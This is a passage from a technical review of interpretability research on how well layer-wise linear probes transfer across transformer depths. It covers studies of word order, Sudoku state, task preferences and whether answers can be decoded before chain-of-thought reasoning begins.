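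Zacharopoulos and colleagues report a case in which accuracy was similarly uninformative. When they applied a probe from the late layers to a group of early ones, it labelled 98.0% of sentences with the usual Greek word order as usual, but also 99.3% of those with the other order. Its accuracy was 49.3%, which on its own would suggest that the scores carried no information about word order. But the AUC was reliably below 0.5, so they did carry some. The one-sided errors suggest that the offset had shifted, whatever else had changed. If the scores had only been reversed around the threshold, both kinds of sentence would have been mislabelled and accuracy would have been well below 50%.

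Changes in noise do affect the AUC. If v is the variance of the probe's scores within each class at the testing layer, the formula becomes

G(i, j) = Φ( w(i)·d(j) / √(2v) )

Later layers add a lot of information unrelated to the answer. If this doubles the spread of the old probe's scores, its AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76 even though the class difference hasn't changed. A probe trained on the later layer may be able to recover the loss by avoiding the noisy directions. In that case, the old probe failed because of the added information, while the representation of the answer stayed the same.

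### Earlier comparisons between layers

Researchers compared layers in related ways before anyone filled in a cross-depth matrix for a model's answers. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which takes the state at a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which converts a vector into scores for the next token. This in effect tests a decoder built for the last layer at every earlier layer, and it assumes that all the layers use the same format.

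Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, checked that assumption for every pair of layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. For each lower layer ℓ and higher layer ℓ′ they fitted a matrix M to minimise

|M h(ℓ) − h(ℓ′)|²

averaged over 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one randomly chosen position in each. They tested it on 3,000 others and compared it with simply using h(ℓ) as a stand-in for h(ℓ′). The fitted matrices predicted the higher layer better throughout both models. In BERT, the unchanged states failed almost completely between most pairs of layers.

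The fitted matrices also helped to predict the model's output. In GPT-2's early layers, the top token decoded from a state mapped to the final layer matched the model's eventual next token 28% to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher for mapped states than for unmapped ones.

Yom Din and colleagues trained a new matrix for each pair of layers, so the matrix could undo a rotation that would make a probe fail if it were transferred unaltered. If the fitted matrix gives good results and the unchanged state gives poor ones, this suggests that information has survived in a new format. But the fit is scored on every coordinate of the state, and the answer may account for very little of it, so these results don't show that any particular piece of information has survived.

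In the same year, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set out to repair the logit lens. It had worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often just the input token at more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens gives each layer a translator, a matrix A(ℓ) and an offset b(ℓ), and applies the model's final step to

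A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)

Each translator is trained to match the full model's next-token distribution. Its offset corrects for shifts in the average state, and its matrix corrects for changes of direction and scale.

They then tried each translator at the other layers of Pythia 12B and recorded how much its next-token prediction error rose compared with its error at its own layer. The increase was small overall, especially between nearby layers. It was also smaller between layers whose states varied in similar ways, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the increase in error.

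This matrix was also asymmetric, partly for a reason not covered in the worked example. From about the fifth layer up, a few dimensions of Pythia's states vary enormously. Translators trained on layers with those high-variance dimensions did worse on lower layers without them than translators trained on the lower layers did on the higher ones. The baseline used to measure the penalty may also contribute to the asymmetry. A higher layer is usually closer to the final prediction and easier to decode, so a translator moved upwards can have a small penalty even if it does much worse than that layer's own translator.

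Averaging remains a problem even after correcting for drift. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) broke the states of Pythia models into features, using one trained network for all layers, then repeated the analysis on states passed through tuned-lens translators. With the translators, features appeared active over more layers within a single prompt, but over fewer layers when the activity was pooled across tokens.

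The Jacobian lens, a more recent method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates how a small change at one layer would alter what the model writes now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. It also corrects for changes of format between layers, and the paper reports readable concepts at layers where the logit lens gives nothing useful. Its readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model. *J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* tried the method on that much smaller model and found that it did far worse than the logit lens.

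### Depth as a one-way sequence

Neurons in the cortex send signals back and forth, so a group of them can keep its own activity going. In a forward pass, each layer runs once and passes its output to the next layer. A measure that detects self-sustaining activity in a brain may therefore give meaningless numbers when applied to layers.

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) studies one such measure. It models a population's next state as

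x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

where u is the outside input and A describes what the population does with its own activity. The largest eigenvalue of A, in absolute size, sets how slowly a disturbance fades. In recordings from the frontal cortex and striatum of rats judging streams of clicks, it rose from about 0.90 before the animals committed to a choice to about 0.93 afterwards. At 25 ms a step, a disturbance would take about 240 ms to halve, up from 165.

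The study gives a mathematical reason not to trust this number across layers. In a chain where each stage feeds only the next, every disturbance eventually leaves the chain, so all the eigenvalues of the true A are zero. Estimates of these eigenvalues are extremely sensitive to error. In a chain of K stages, an error of size ε can move them by about ε^(1/K), so with eight stages an error of 0.01 can produce an eigenvalue of 0.56. On a simulated chain, the method returned about 0.5 instead of zero, and the value differed between two halves of the data by more than the whole effect in the rats. On a simulated network with real feedback, it recovered the correct value of 0.90. A transformer adds another difficulty because each layer has its own weights, so no single A describes them all.

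Across the layers of two language models, the measure stayed around or above 1, with one isolated spike, and the study draws no conclusion from it. A cross-depth matrix does not assume that the same rule takes the model from each layer to the next, so it avoids this problem. But it can show only that a format persists from layer to layer, not that the model has settled into a self-sustaining state like the one some theories of decision-making propose for the brain.

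The same study looked for the layer at which an answer first appears. It gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B 20 true statements, each of which required looking up one fact to reach another, and applied the logit lens at the position just before the final word. It defined the commit layer as the first layer at which the correct word's first token ranked top. This happened for 7 statements in Qwen, at layers 24 to 27 of 28, and for 16 in Llama, at layers 20 to 28 of 32. The median commit layer was 25 in both models.

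These numbers come from very few statements, and the study's definition of commitment is weaker than the one used here because it does not require the answer to stay on top or to drive the output. The study also treats the commit layer as a property of the read-out. The logit lens may also make the answer seem to appear later than it does. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, it produced nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the tuned lens found sensible predictions earlier, using the same hidden states. The late layers in Qwen and Llama may therefore convert the answer to the output format after an earlier layer has worked it out in a different one.

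## Three tests across layers: word order, Sudoku and preferences

Three studies published in 2026 trained probes at some layers of a language model and tested them at others. Their probes decode the word order of a Greek sentence, the state of a Sudoku board and how strongly a model prefers a task, rather than the eventual answer to a question. In all three, a probe works over a broad range of layers and fails outside it. The reasons for the failures are less clear than they appear from the matrices of results.

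### Greek word order

In the Greek for "The teacher that the student likes is leaving", a speaker can put "the student" before or after "likes", because the case endings show who likes whom. The usual, or canonical, order puts the subject first. Zacharopoulos and colleagues generated 128 sentences from templates, in pairs that differ only in the word order inside the relative clause, and ran them through Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a 32-layer Greek and English model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

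Their probes used summary statistics of the residual stream rather than its raw values. At each layer, the stream's values for the tokens after the word for "that" form a table with one row per token and one column per dimension. The researchers reduced each table to four numbers: its mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how much they tend toward extremes). A logistic regression predicted the word order from these four numbers.

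As a check, they ran the same analysis on the tokens up to "that", where the two versions of a sentence are identical, and the AUC stayed at chance (0.5). On the later tokens, the AUC rose above chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and fell back towards chance at the top. In the cross-depth matrix, probes from about layers 5 to 19 worked on a wide range of other layers, while probes from higher layers transferred less well.

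The researchers also trained a single probe on layers 20 to 31 together and tested it on each layer from 0 to 19. Its AUC was reliably below 0.5 over a continuous run of early layers. Across layers, the dominant probe weights changed sign around layer 22. They conclude that the late layers recode word order towards the canonical form rather than simply losing it. The same pattern appeared in a larger set of 1,024 sentences and in two fine-tuned variants of the model.

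### Does the word-order code reverse?

The late probe classified 99.3% of non-canonical sentences as canonical, but it also classified 98.0% of canonical sentences that way, which mostly points to the shift in offset described earlier. Zacharopoulos and colleagues argue that lost information would not produce such one-sided results, and that a mismatched probe would make noisy errors. However, a probe that detects nothing about word order would also produce one-sided results if all its scores had moved past the threshold.

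Only the 1.3-point gap between the two percentages is relevant to a reversal. With 64 sentences of each kind, that gap is less than one sentence per layer. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the two rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.39. If one more canonical sentence per layer crossed the threshold, that estimate would be above 0.5.

The claim of a reversal therefore depends on the measured AUC, which uses the ranking of all the sentences. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes, likewise treats an AUC of about 0.40 on new wordings as a systematic inversion of the ranking rather than a missing signal.

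An inverted ranking still doesn't mean that the code has reversed. The AUC falls below 0.5 whenever the angle between two sets of weights exceeds 90 degrees, and with only four features, unrelated sets are often that far apart. If the four statistics carry a signal of s = 2 with equal noise in each, about one in five random sets of weights would score 0.24 or lower. With 4,096 dimensions instead of four, nearly all random directions would score between 0.48 and 0.52.

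Even in the full residual stream, a random direction can score far from chance, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tested whether a probe for conflicts between a text and a model's own knowledge carries over to a new task. On one comparison of 170 statements, 95% of random directions had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91 at the last layer. The trained probe's AUCs of 0.22 and 0.18 at two lower layers were significantly below 0.5, but random directions often scored as low there.

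Zacharopoulos and colleagues compared their AUCs with 0.5 but do not report a comparison with random weights. Testing against 0.5 cannot replace that comparison, because an arbitrary set of weights keeps roughly the same AUC whichever sentences the researcher holds out. The results on the larger set make it unlikely that the late probe's weights are just noise, but they do not show whether the late code is the early one reversed or a different code that happens to lie at an obtuse angle to it. The change of sign at layer 22 is better evidence for a reversal, because the researchers report that all four weights changed sign. But word order is becoming hard to decode at that layer, and weights fitted to a weak signal are less reliable.

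How researchers split the data can also push scores below chance. Yen's training data came in pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated pairs across the training and test sets, accuracy at one layer was 24%. It rose to 56% when Yen kept the pairs together. The Greek sentences also come in such pairs, and Zacharopoulos and colleagues do not report whether they kept them together. The effect there is probably small, though, because a probe with four features can memorise little about individual sentences.

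The reversal, if real, is in the four statistics and not necessarily in any direction in the residual stream. For example, non-canonical order might raise the variance of the activations in the middle layers and lower it in the late ones. A probe trained on the variance would then reverse even if the direction that carries word order stayed the same. That direction could also change without affecting the statistics. The researchers note that the canonical order is also the more frequent one, so the probes may track frequency, and that they would need to intervene on the model to show that it recodes word order.

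### The state of a Sudoku board

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on records of a conventional solver working through 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each record starts with the puzzle's clues, where a single token gives both a digit and its cell. A marker ends the clues, and the solver's placements follow, including guesses it later abandons. The trained model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

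The probes read the residual stream at the marker, after the model has seen every clue but before it has placed any digits. This is the counterpart of the pre-CoT position. Each probe predicts one fact about the current board, such as whether row 3 already contains a 7, rather than the solution. There is one probe for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, or 243 in total. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained them on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280. The predictions were perfect in the middle layers. Probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80%, which suggests that the model organises the board by the rows, columns and boxes that the rules of Sudoku refer to.

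In the cross-depth matrix, probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while those from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly at one another's layers. Kniazev and Fijalkow call this a sharp phase transition and conclude that the representation of the board first appears at layer 4 and stays stable through layer 7.

The stability is convincing, because a probe can hardly get near-perfect accuracy at another layer by accident. The sharpness is less convincing, because the matrix shows exact-match accuracy, which counts a case as correct only if every prediction in a group is right. If a group contains nine independent predictions, exact-match accuracy is 39% when each is right 90% of the time and 91% when each is right 99% of the time. A modest improvement in individual predictions from one layer to the next can therefore look sudden.

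Exact-match accuracy also depends on each probe's threshold. The early probes may have failed because the direction changed, the scores shifted, or those layers held too little information to train a good probe. AUCs for each pair of training and test layers would help distinguish these possibilities, but Kniazev and Fijalkow report AUCs only for probes tested at their own layer and for transfer between solving steps.

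They also tested whether the model uses the directions the probes found. They took 300 boards containing only the clues, and the same boards with the next digit added. For that digit, they copied the components along the row, column and box directions from the later state into the earlier one. The patched state should represent the digit as already on the board, so the model should no longer place it. Before patching, the right placement had an average score of 16.8. Patching lowered this score by 25 at layer 4 and by at least 8 at every layer, and the model's top choice changed in at least 95% of cases. The effect in the lowest layers suggests that they already contain something relevant to the board, even if it is not in the layer-4 probes' format.

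### When the threshold fails and the code does not

Kniazev and Fijalkow then applied the same probes, unchanged, to later steps of the solution. Exact-match accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the grid filled up, but the AUC of the probes from layers 4 to 7 stayed at about 1.0 throughout, and that of the layer-8 probes dipped only to about 0.98. The high AUC suggests that the fall in accuracy does not reflect a dynamic code.

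The researchers attribute the drop to the decision threshold. Training fits each probe's constant b to boards at the end of the clues, when many digits are still missing from the rows, columns and boxes. By the end of a solution, almost none are missing, so the best threshold is different.

The scores themselves must have shifted as the grid filled, along with the mix of present and absent digits. If only the mix had changed, a threshold that separated the two groups' scores would still separate them. If every score falls far enough, the ranking stays the same but a fixed threshold labels nearly every digit absent. The layer-8 probes come close to this extreme. Late in the solution, their AUC stayed high while their mean squared error approached 1.0, the value for predictions that are confident and wrong.

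The AUC at the very end is based on few absent digits. With one empty cell left, its digit is missing from one row, one column and one box, so only three of the 243 facts are negative. Across 1,280 puzzles, each probe gets about 16 negative cases on average, which is enough to detect a large loss of information but not a small one.

A model can also have a stable code for the board without having one for its next move. Kniazev and Fijalkow examined boards with a cell that can hold only one digit. Just before the perceptron in the last layer, the correct digit ranked first among the nine for that cell in 98.8% of cases. In that perceptron, 91 neurons each respond when a particular cell has one candidate left, and they raise the scores of all nine digits for that cell. On boards with two such cells, the researchers replaced the output of one cell's neurons with its average. The probability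 of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59, while the score of the correct digit in the other cell barely changed. The state of the board was readable from layer 4, but the last layer still had a large effect on which cell the model filled.

### Preferences between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, come closest to reading a decision. They offered Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000 and recorded which one it chose. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, which is higher for tasks the model tends to pick. They then trained linear probes to predict this utility from the residual stream at the token that closes the user's message. The probes therefore predict how much the model values a task, not which of two tasks it is about to choose.

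They scored the probes by the Pearson correlation r between predicted and measured utilities. Like the AUC, r stays the same if every score doubles or rises by a fixed amount, so a drifting threshold cannot cause a failed transfer here. An r reliably below zero would correspond to an AUC below 0.5.

The researchers tested 20 layers, from layer 2 to layer 59. The correlation was already about 0.6 at layer 2 and rose smoothly to a plateau of about 0.83 around layer 30, with no distinct layer at which preferences appear. The cosine similarities between the probes' weights show more structure, with a loose early group at layers 2 to 17 and a tighter late group at layers 29 to 59. In the late group, any two probes have a cosine of at least 0.5, and neighbouring ones at least 0.8. Early probes are nearly at right angles to late ones.

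The transfer matrix has the same two regions. A probe trained at any layer from about 26 upwards predicts utilities well at any other layer in that range. Probes transfer poorly between the early and late layers, in both directions. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the model has one preference axis that is stable across most of the network.

The transfer scores support this better than the cosines do. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two directions that far apart are hard to describe as a single axis. But a probe's weights also depend on the noise, so two probes can point in different directions and still make similar predictions. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on the same layer under different character prompts and found that the average cosine between them was only 0.09, yet the probes predicted one another's utilities with an average r of about 0.44.

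The gap between the early and late groups is harder to interpret because it has two possible explanations that can't be distinguished using a cross-depth matrix. The model may represent the same preference in two formats. Or the early probes may mostly be detecting what a task is about, which predicts its utility fairly well because the model tends to avoid harmful requests. In that case, the two groups differ in content.

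### Steering along the preference direction

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the residual stream at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. They used 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. At layer 23, with a strength of 6% of the stream's average length, the model chose the task where they had added the direction about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose the same task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after looking at the results, so the exact range is exploratory.

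Steering worked mainly at layers 17 to 26, using the direction from each layer's own probe, and stopped working above layer 35. The best layer, 23, is just below the block in which one probe works at every layer. Steering therefore did little at most of the layers with the stable code, although the researchers describe these experiments as acting on the shared axis.

A second intervention gives a possible reason. Gilg and colleagues saved the state at the token that closes the message and pasted it into a run with the same two tasks in the opposite order. If that state carries the choice, the model should now pick the other task. This almost never happened up to layer 24. It happened more than half the time between layers 28 and 34, then dropped back to near zero at layer 35, apparently because the model had already used the information from this token. Probes could still read the preference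 there up to layer 59, so the signal stays decodable and stable for about 25 layers in which replacing it no longer changes the choice.

The direction can control choices, but the model does not depend on it. When the researchers removed it from every token, only 1% to 2% of choices changed, while removing a random direction changed between 3% and 25%. They suggest that the choice is spread over enough other directions for the model to work without this one, though removing a single direction out of 5,376 may also be too small a change to have much effect.

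Good decoding did not guarantee successful steering either. In the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe's correlation with utility was 0.946 at its best layer. Steering there shifted the probability of choosing the favoured task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, but steering up to 40 times as strongly did not help much.

The study mainly tested whether a model uses the same direction when a prompt gives it a different persona. Under a prompt describing a cruel man, Gemma's preferences correlated at −0.15 with its usual ones. The probe trained without that prompt still weakly predicted the preferences under it, at +0.24. Steering with the same direction worked under all six persona prompts and moved the average chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95%.

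A probe can also seem to reverse when the model's preferences change, as they did with the cruel character. When the model's reply carries out a task, the probe normally scores benign tasks above harmful ones, but under the cruel prompt it did the opposite. The probe's readings had followed the model's new preferences, but anyone who judged them against the usual preferences might conclude that the format had reversed. A researcher who finds below-chance transfer between two conditions has to check that the old labels still apply before drawing that conclusion. Across the layers of one forward pass, outdated labels are less of a concern when the label is a fixed fact about the input, like Greek word order, than when it is an answer the model may still revise.

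### Comparing the three matrices

| | Word order | Sudoku board | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the probe | Four statistics over several tokens | Residual stream at one token | Residual stream at one token |
| Score | AUC | Exact-match accuracy | Pearson correlation |
| Layers with good transfer | About 5 to 19 of 0 to 31 | 4 to 7 of 1 to 8 | About 26 to 59, the highest tested |
| Reversal | Late probe on early layers | Exact-match accuracy cannot show one | None reported |

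All three matrices contain a broad block of layers that share a format, with the lowest layers outside it. None has the narrow diagonal band that King and Dehaene associate with a chain of changing patterns. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) proposes a way of choosing a probe's layer that suits this block structure, which is to follow a concept's direction from layer to layer and use the point where it settles.

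The residual stream carries information forward by default, which partly explains why blocks appear, so the Sudoku and preference matrices do not show that later layers actively maintain the information. A reversal would be more informative, but the only one reported comes from the study whose probes took four summary numbers as input, and it is the least certain of the main findings.

The blocks also end in different places. The format for preferences lasts to the highest layer tested, and the format for the Sudoku board lasts almost to the top of its model, but the format for word order ends about two thirds of the way up. This may be because a model needs word order to work out what a sentence means but makes little use of it when predicting the next word. The studies also differ in their models, features and scores, so we cannot conclude from the matrices that the content causes the difference.

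Later layers may reorganise the whole residual stream, turning most directions regardless of what they encode. In that case, the change of sign in the Greek study would have little to do with syntax. None of the three studies reports a control for this across layers. For a yes-or-no answer, a researcher could split the questions into two random groups and measure how far the difference between the groups' average states turns from layer to layer. Only if the direction separating yes from no turned further than this would the result suggest that the model had re-encoded the answer in particular.

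## Answers read before the reasoning begins

By the end of the prompt, a model has read the whole sentence or Sudoku board, but it may not yet have an answer. Several groups have looked for one at that point, or soon after, by training a probe at each layer and testing it at the same layer. No published study appears to have trained probes for the eventual answer at every layer and tested each one at all the other layers before the chain of thought begins. The existing results therefore show only whether the answer can be decoded before the reasoning. Probes predict it almost perfectly on some tasks, but on others their accuracy is close to chance until the last step of the reasoning.

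### Four yes-or-no tasks

The most detailed evidence for early answers comes from Cox and colleagues, who tested five models trained to follow instructions: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. They used four tasks, including Sports Understanding, which contains the Mbappe question. In Anachronisms, the models judge whether a sentence contains something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the bombardment of Iwo Jima. In Social Chemistry, they judge whether an action, such as "telling on people", is acceptable. In Logical Deduction, they read a description of an order, such as that of three books on a shelf, and judge whether a statement about it is plausible.

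Each prompt contains four worked examples with reasoning and offers yes and no as options A and B, in random order. The researchers built one probe per layer from the average hidden states for yes and for no at the colon that ends the prompt. The probes predict yes or no rather than the letter, so a model's habit of picking the first option can't raise their accuracy.

This table shows the probe scores alongside three tests of how much the models rely on their reasoning. The values are ranges over the five models, except for the gain in accuracy, which is an average.

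| Task | AUC of the best probe | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed without reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social Chemistry | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports Understanding | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

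The AUC is above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 model-task pairs. Each score comes from the layer where the probe did best on the test questions, which inflates the score slightly. With 500 test questions, choosing the best of several dozen layers might add a few hundredths to a weak score such as 0.69, but it can't explain a score of 0.99.

An appendix plots the AUC at every layer, which gives the diagonal of a cross-depth matrix but none of its other entries.

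### What the probe scores track

A probe could do well by detecting the correct answer, which a capable model will usually give. The results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B suggest that more is involved. After reasoning, this model got only 67% of the Anachronisms questions right, yet its probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. If half the sentences contain an anachronism, a probe that detected only the correct answer would score at most about 0.80. The state at the colon must therefore also contain information about which questions the model will get wrong. (The probe might still be picking up the first words the model is about to write rather than a decision, which needs separate controls.)

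The low scores on Logical Deduction are harder to interpret. Cox and colleagues expected them because models benefit from reasoning on this task, so they probably compute the answer while writing out their reasoning. Across the four tasks, the AUC tends to be lower where reasoning helps more. But the relationship is loose. Reasoning improves accuracy by about the same amount on Sports Understanding and Logical Deduction, yet the average AUC is 0.91 on the first and 0.75 on the second.

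Within Logical Deduction, the pattern is reversed. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, and had the best probe, at 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst probe, at 0.688, so its low score probably doesn't mean that it worked out the right answer while reasoning. Five models are too few to establish a trend.

Part of the explanation may be that the models picked each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose a model leans towards yes on half the questions and no on the other half, and follows its lean 80% of the time. Even a probe that read every lean perfectly would have an AUC of only 0.80. A low AUC still means that the answer was not fixed at the end of the prompt, but chance may fix it later, rather than useful computation.

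### Removing the reasoning and replacing it

Cox and colleagues also intervened on the text by replacing the model's reasoning with an ellipsis, followed by "So the best answer is:". They did this for 50 questions that each model had answered correctly on each task. In 18 of the 20 model-task pairs, at most 20% of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on Sports Understanding, where 52% of answers changed for Gemma 2 9B and 32% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

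The researchers treat this as direct evidence that the answer usually does not depend on the reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the answer existed at the colon, because the inserted words give the model several more forward passes to form one, as in other forced-answering tests. On Logical Deduction, none of the 50 answers from Qwen 2.5 3B changed, although the probe's AUC was only 0.690. The model may have computed the answer during the extra passes, or already encoded it in a form that a simple linear probe does not detect.

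The wording of the prompt also makes a difference. In a separate test, where the worked examples contained no reasoning and the instructions asked only for an answer, the same model's accuracy on Logical Deduction was 72.4%, compared with 83.2% with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model must have answered incorrectly at least 13% of the questions it got right with reasoning, which would be six or seven in a sample of 50. The ellipsis test found no such questions. Cox and colleagues note that the ellipsis version is probably easier because its worked examples still demonstrate how to reason about the task.

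Gemma 2 9B shows the opposite mismatch on Sports Understanding. Its probe reached 0.956 before the reasoning began, but more than half of the model's correct answers changed when the reasoning was removed. The ellipsis may have confused the model. If it didn't, the answer was already decodable, but the model often could not use it yet.

In the other intervention, GPT-5 made small edits to each model's reasoning so that it implied the wrong answer without stating it. On Anachronisms, these edits changed more than half of every model's answers, even though removing the reasoning changed at most 14%.

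The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose the model answers yes whenever its total evidence for yes is positive. The question contributes +3, and the model's own reasoning usually adds +2. Without the reasoning, the total is +3 and the answer stays yes. If a misleading chain that contributes −5 replaces the reasoning, the total is −2 and the answer becomes no. The model had formed an answer from the question but still took in new evidence.

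Nothing in the architecture protects an early answer from misleading reasoning, because when the model writes its final answer, attention can draw on the state at the colon, the question and every sentence of the reasoning. The effect of a bad argument may also depend on the subject. A false statement about when something was invented can determine whether a sentence is anachronistic, whereas changing a few words is less likely to make a rude act acceptable. On Social Chemistry, misleading reasoning changed only 10% to 38% of answers.

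These changes show that an early answer offers limited protection if the model's own reasoning goes wrong. They do not rule out commitment, because the misleading chain came from outside the model.

### Steering towards the wrong answer

To find out whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues chose the layer with the best probe and edited the residual stream there:

h′ = h + αw

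Here w is the probe's direction, and α sets the strength and sign of the edit. They applied the edit at every token after the prompt, on questions the model had answered correctly, and always steered towards the wrong answer. They raised the strength from 0 to 20 in steps of 2, but stopped many of these series early because the model no longer produced an answer they could parse.

Any large disturbance might change some answers, so for each question they also steered along a random direction at right angles to w, with the same length and applied in the same way, as a baseline. Steering along w changed more answers than this baseline for every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random directions changed fewer of their answers.

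The baseline generally levelled off at about 50%, the rate expected if the model were guessing between two options. The comparison probably understates the probe's effect a little, because the baseline questions included some the model had originally got wrong, where its answers are likely to be less firm. It could also overstate the effect, because a random direction may carry very little information that the model uses. A stricter control would steer along a direction that separates the questions by some other property, such as their topic.

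### How the steered reasoning fails

The researchers used GPT-5-mini to check whether the responses in which steering had produced the wrong answer contained a false premise, and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. They call false premises with a valid conclusion *confabulation*, and true premises with a conclusion that does not follow *non-entailment*. In one example of confabulation, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. In one example of non-entailment, a model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.

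They use these failures to argue against two other explanations of the steering results. Confabulation suggests that steering does more than wreck the model's reasoning, because the model has to produce false premises that fit the answer it will give. Non-entailment is evidence that the direction doesn't change the model's answer only by changing the content of its reasoning, since the answer changes while the premises remain correct.

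Both arguments rest on a minority of the cases. In a random sample of 200 responses, the judge classified 47 as confabulations and 40 as non-entailments. Another 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. Responses with both faults became more common as the steering grew stronger, so reasoning collapse probably explains many of the changed answers at high strengths. To check the judge's consistency, the researchers had it classify the same 200 responses again. It gave the same label 81.5% of the time, and 13 of the 47 confabulations were relabelled as having both faults.

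### What steering leaves open about the colon

The direction came from the state at the colon, but the edits changed only later tokens. They show that a direction found before the reasoning can change the answer when added to those tokens, but not that the original state at the colon causes the answer.

The edits also continued while the model stated its answer. Steering may therefore have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no" at that point, which would produce non-entailment without any early decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the edits before the final-answer phrase. They claim to have found a causal direction that is relevant to the answer and available before the reasoning, but they take no position on whether steering alters a mechanism of early commitment.

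A more direct test would edit only the state at the colon, or replace it with the state from a question with the opposite answer, and then let the model write freely. Gilg and colleagues ran this kind of test for preferences between tasks. If the answer changed, that would show that the state at the colon matters. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because later tokens can attend to the question again and rebuild the answer from it.

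Cox and colleagues doubt that a model has a dedicated feature for "my answer is no" and suggest that their probes find general concepts such as "implausible". To check, they applied the model's final step to each probe's direction and listed the tokens with the highest scores. In Gemma 2 2B, the direction for unacceptable actions gives "warning" and "nightmare", and the one for implausible sports sentences gives "unlikely". But the lists also include "marriage", "schools" and fragments of foreign words, so they support the interpretation only weakly.

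The results were different in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI trained to reason at length. The answer could be read before the reasoning began on Anachronisms, with an AUC above 0.9, but the AUC was considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering had a negligible effect compared with the baseline on all four tasks. Cox and colleagues speculate that such models rely more on what they write.

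### Arithmetic that takes more than one step

Questions that need intermediate results give a very different picture. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models short chains of equations, such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

The worked examples taught the models to copy out each equation before solving it. Here a model would restate both equations, work out that B is 5, restate the equation for A, substitute 5 for B and get 6. Every value is a single digit. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each combination of layer and token position, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 others for testing. The label was the correct value, which was almost always the model's own answer because most of the models solved nearly every problem.

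In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe at any layer and prompt position identified the final answer, A, only 17.9% of the time. Five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8%, which suggests that their probes did little more than predict the most common digit. Before the reasoning, probes identified the intermediate value, B, in 50.5% of cases. Accuracy first passed 90% for B around the point where the model writes "B = 5", and for A around "A = 6". In both cases, accuracy rose a few tokens before the digit appeared in the text.

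Kudo and colleagues then replaced internal states with states from a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the written reasoning fixed. Replacing states in the reasoning often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, but replacing states in the prompt had little effect. Each result depended mainly on the most recent place where the model had written the required information. They conclude that the reasoning in this setting is faithful to the answer.

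The output format favours that conclusion because the models copy each equation before solving it, so they don't need to look back at the prompt. Keeping the written reasoning fixed also removes any influence an early state might have on what the model writes. Kudo and colleagues place that influence outside the scope of their study, though it is a large part of what post-hoc reasoning means.

### How a probe can learn the sums itself

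An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), concluded instead that models solve one-step subproblems before they start reasoning. Its probes read B from the prompt with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 50.5% in the 2026 version for the same model and the same kind of problem.

The important difference is probably in how the data was divided. In the 2026 version, an arithmetic expression such as "2 + 3" never appears in both the training and the test problems. The researchers introduced this rule to stop the probes from memorising answers. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, so each can appear dozens of times in 10,000 training problems. Without this rule, a probe could learn that states containing "2 + 3" have the label 5, even if the model had not yet added the numbers.

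The lower figure may instead be an underestimate. A probe trained on some expressions can fail on new ones because the states also differ in other ways, even when the model has computed the value. Also, 50.5% is well above chance for a single digit, so the model seems to have done part of the computation before the reasoning began.

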